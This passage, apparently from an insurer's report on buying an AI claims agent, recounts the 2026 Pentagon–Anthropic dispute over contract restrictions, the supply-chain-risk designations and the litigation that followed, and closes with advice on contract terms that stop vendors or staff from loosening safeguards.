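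The clearest public examples of developers adapting to a customer involve the American military, and in those cases the customer wanted fewer restrictions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to run on the American government's highly restricted classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and that the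 company refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Vincent notes is typically reserved for foreign adversaries. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

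The dispute is mainly about what people may do with a model, not whether the model follows its instructions. But the government also raised a problem that every customer has. A Pentagon memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights. It also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made the department doubt that the software would keep working when needed. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes another concern, that undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer called trust the main issue and said that new red lines were a real prospect.

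A customer is entitled to worry about hidden restrictions and unannounced changes, and the insurer has been asking its bidders about both. If a bidder gave a bad answer, the insurer would negotiate disclosure, tests and notice, or buy elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer similarly argued in court that if the government didn't trust the model, it could simply decide not to do business with the company, and that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first.

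Critics of the Pentagon's term also think it offers little protection. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argued in February that "lawful purposes" depends on classified interpretations and official discretion, and that a developer has no practical way to check compliance once its model is inside classified systems. By this report's standard of evidence, the term is the buyer's equivalent of a stock answer. The government can reply that elected officials and courts should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. That is a serious point, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish this one.

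Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, and it has won one case and lost the other. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin found the first designation unlawful on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin found a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk.

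On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones for ever. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

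In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading could make vendors less candid about their alignment work. This section's scoring rewards vendors for openly describing how they shape their models' behaviour, but under that reading, such a description would give the government material for a designation.

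Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief arguing that the designation was a pretext and that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation stands and the California ruling against the first remains in effect.

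The case is mixed evidence about leverage. One of the world's largest buyers could not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, even though the company told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But Just Security notes that xAI reportedly agreed that week to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions, so the buyer could get what it wanted elsewhere. Just Security urged the developers to refuse together, since the scarcity of frontier models gives them leverage only if they act collectively.

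Changing supplier was still slow. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that more than six months later, the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work. The insurer's 90 days of continued service after termination may therefore be too short if it gives the claims agent access to many of its systems.

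The dispute could affect the insurer indirectly. If B's product runs on Claude and B wants to sell to the Pentagon, B may switch to another developer's model, and the insurer's test results would no longer apply. The insurer can ask B whether it plans to switch.

Private customers can press a vendor to weaken safeguards too. A larger insurer might ask B to remove the approval check because it slows down claims, and B might then remove it for everybody. The smaller insurer can ask B, "When did a customer last want a safeguard removed, and what did you do?" Its own staff may also want safeguards loosened. A claims manager with 900 open files may ask B to raise the $5,000 limit for a week, so the contract should require B to get a second signature from the insurer before loosening any safeguard.
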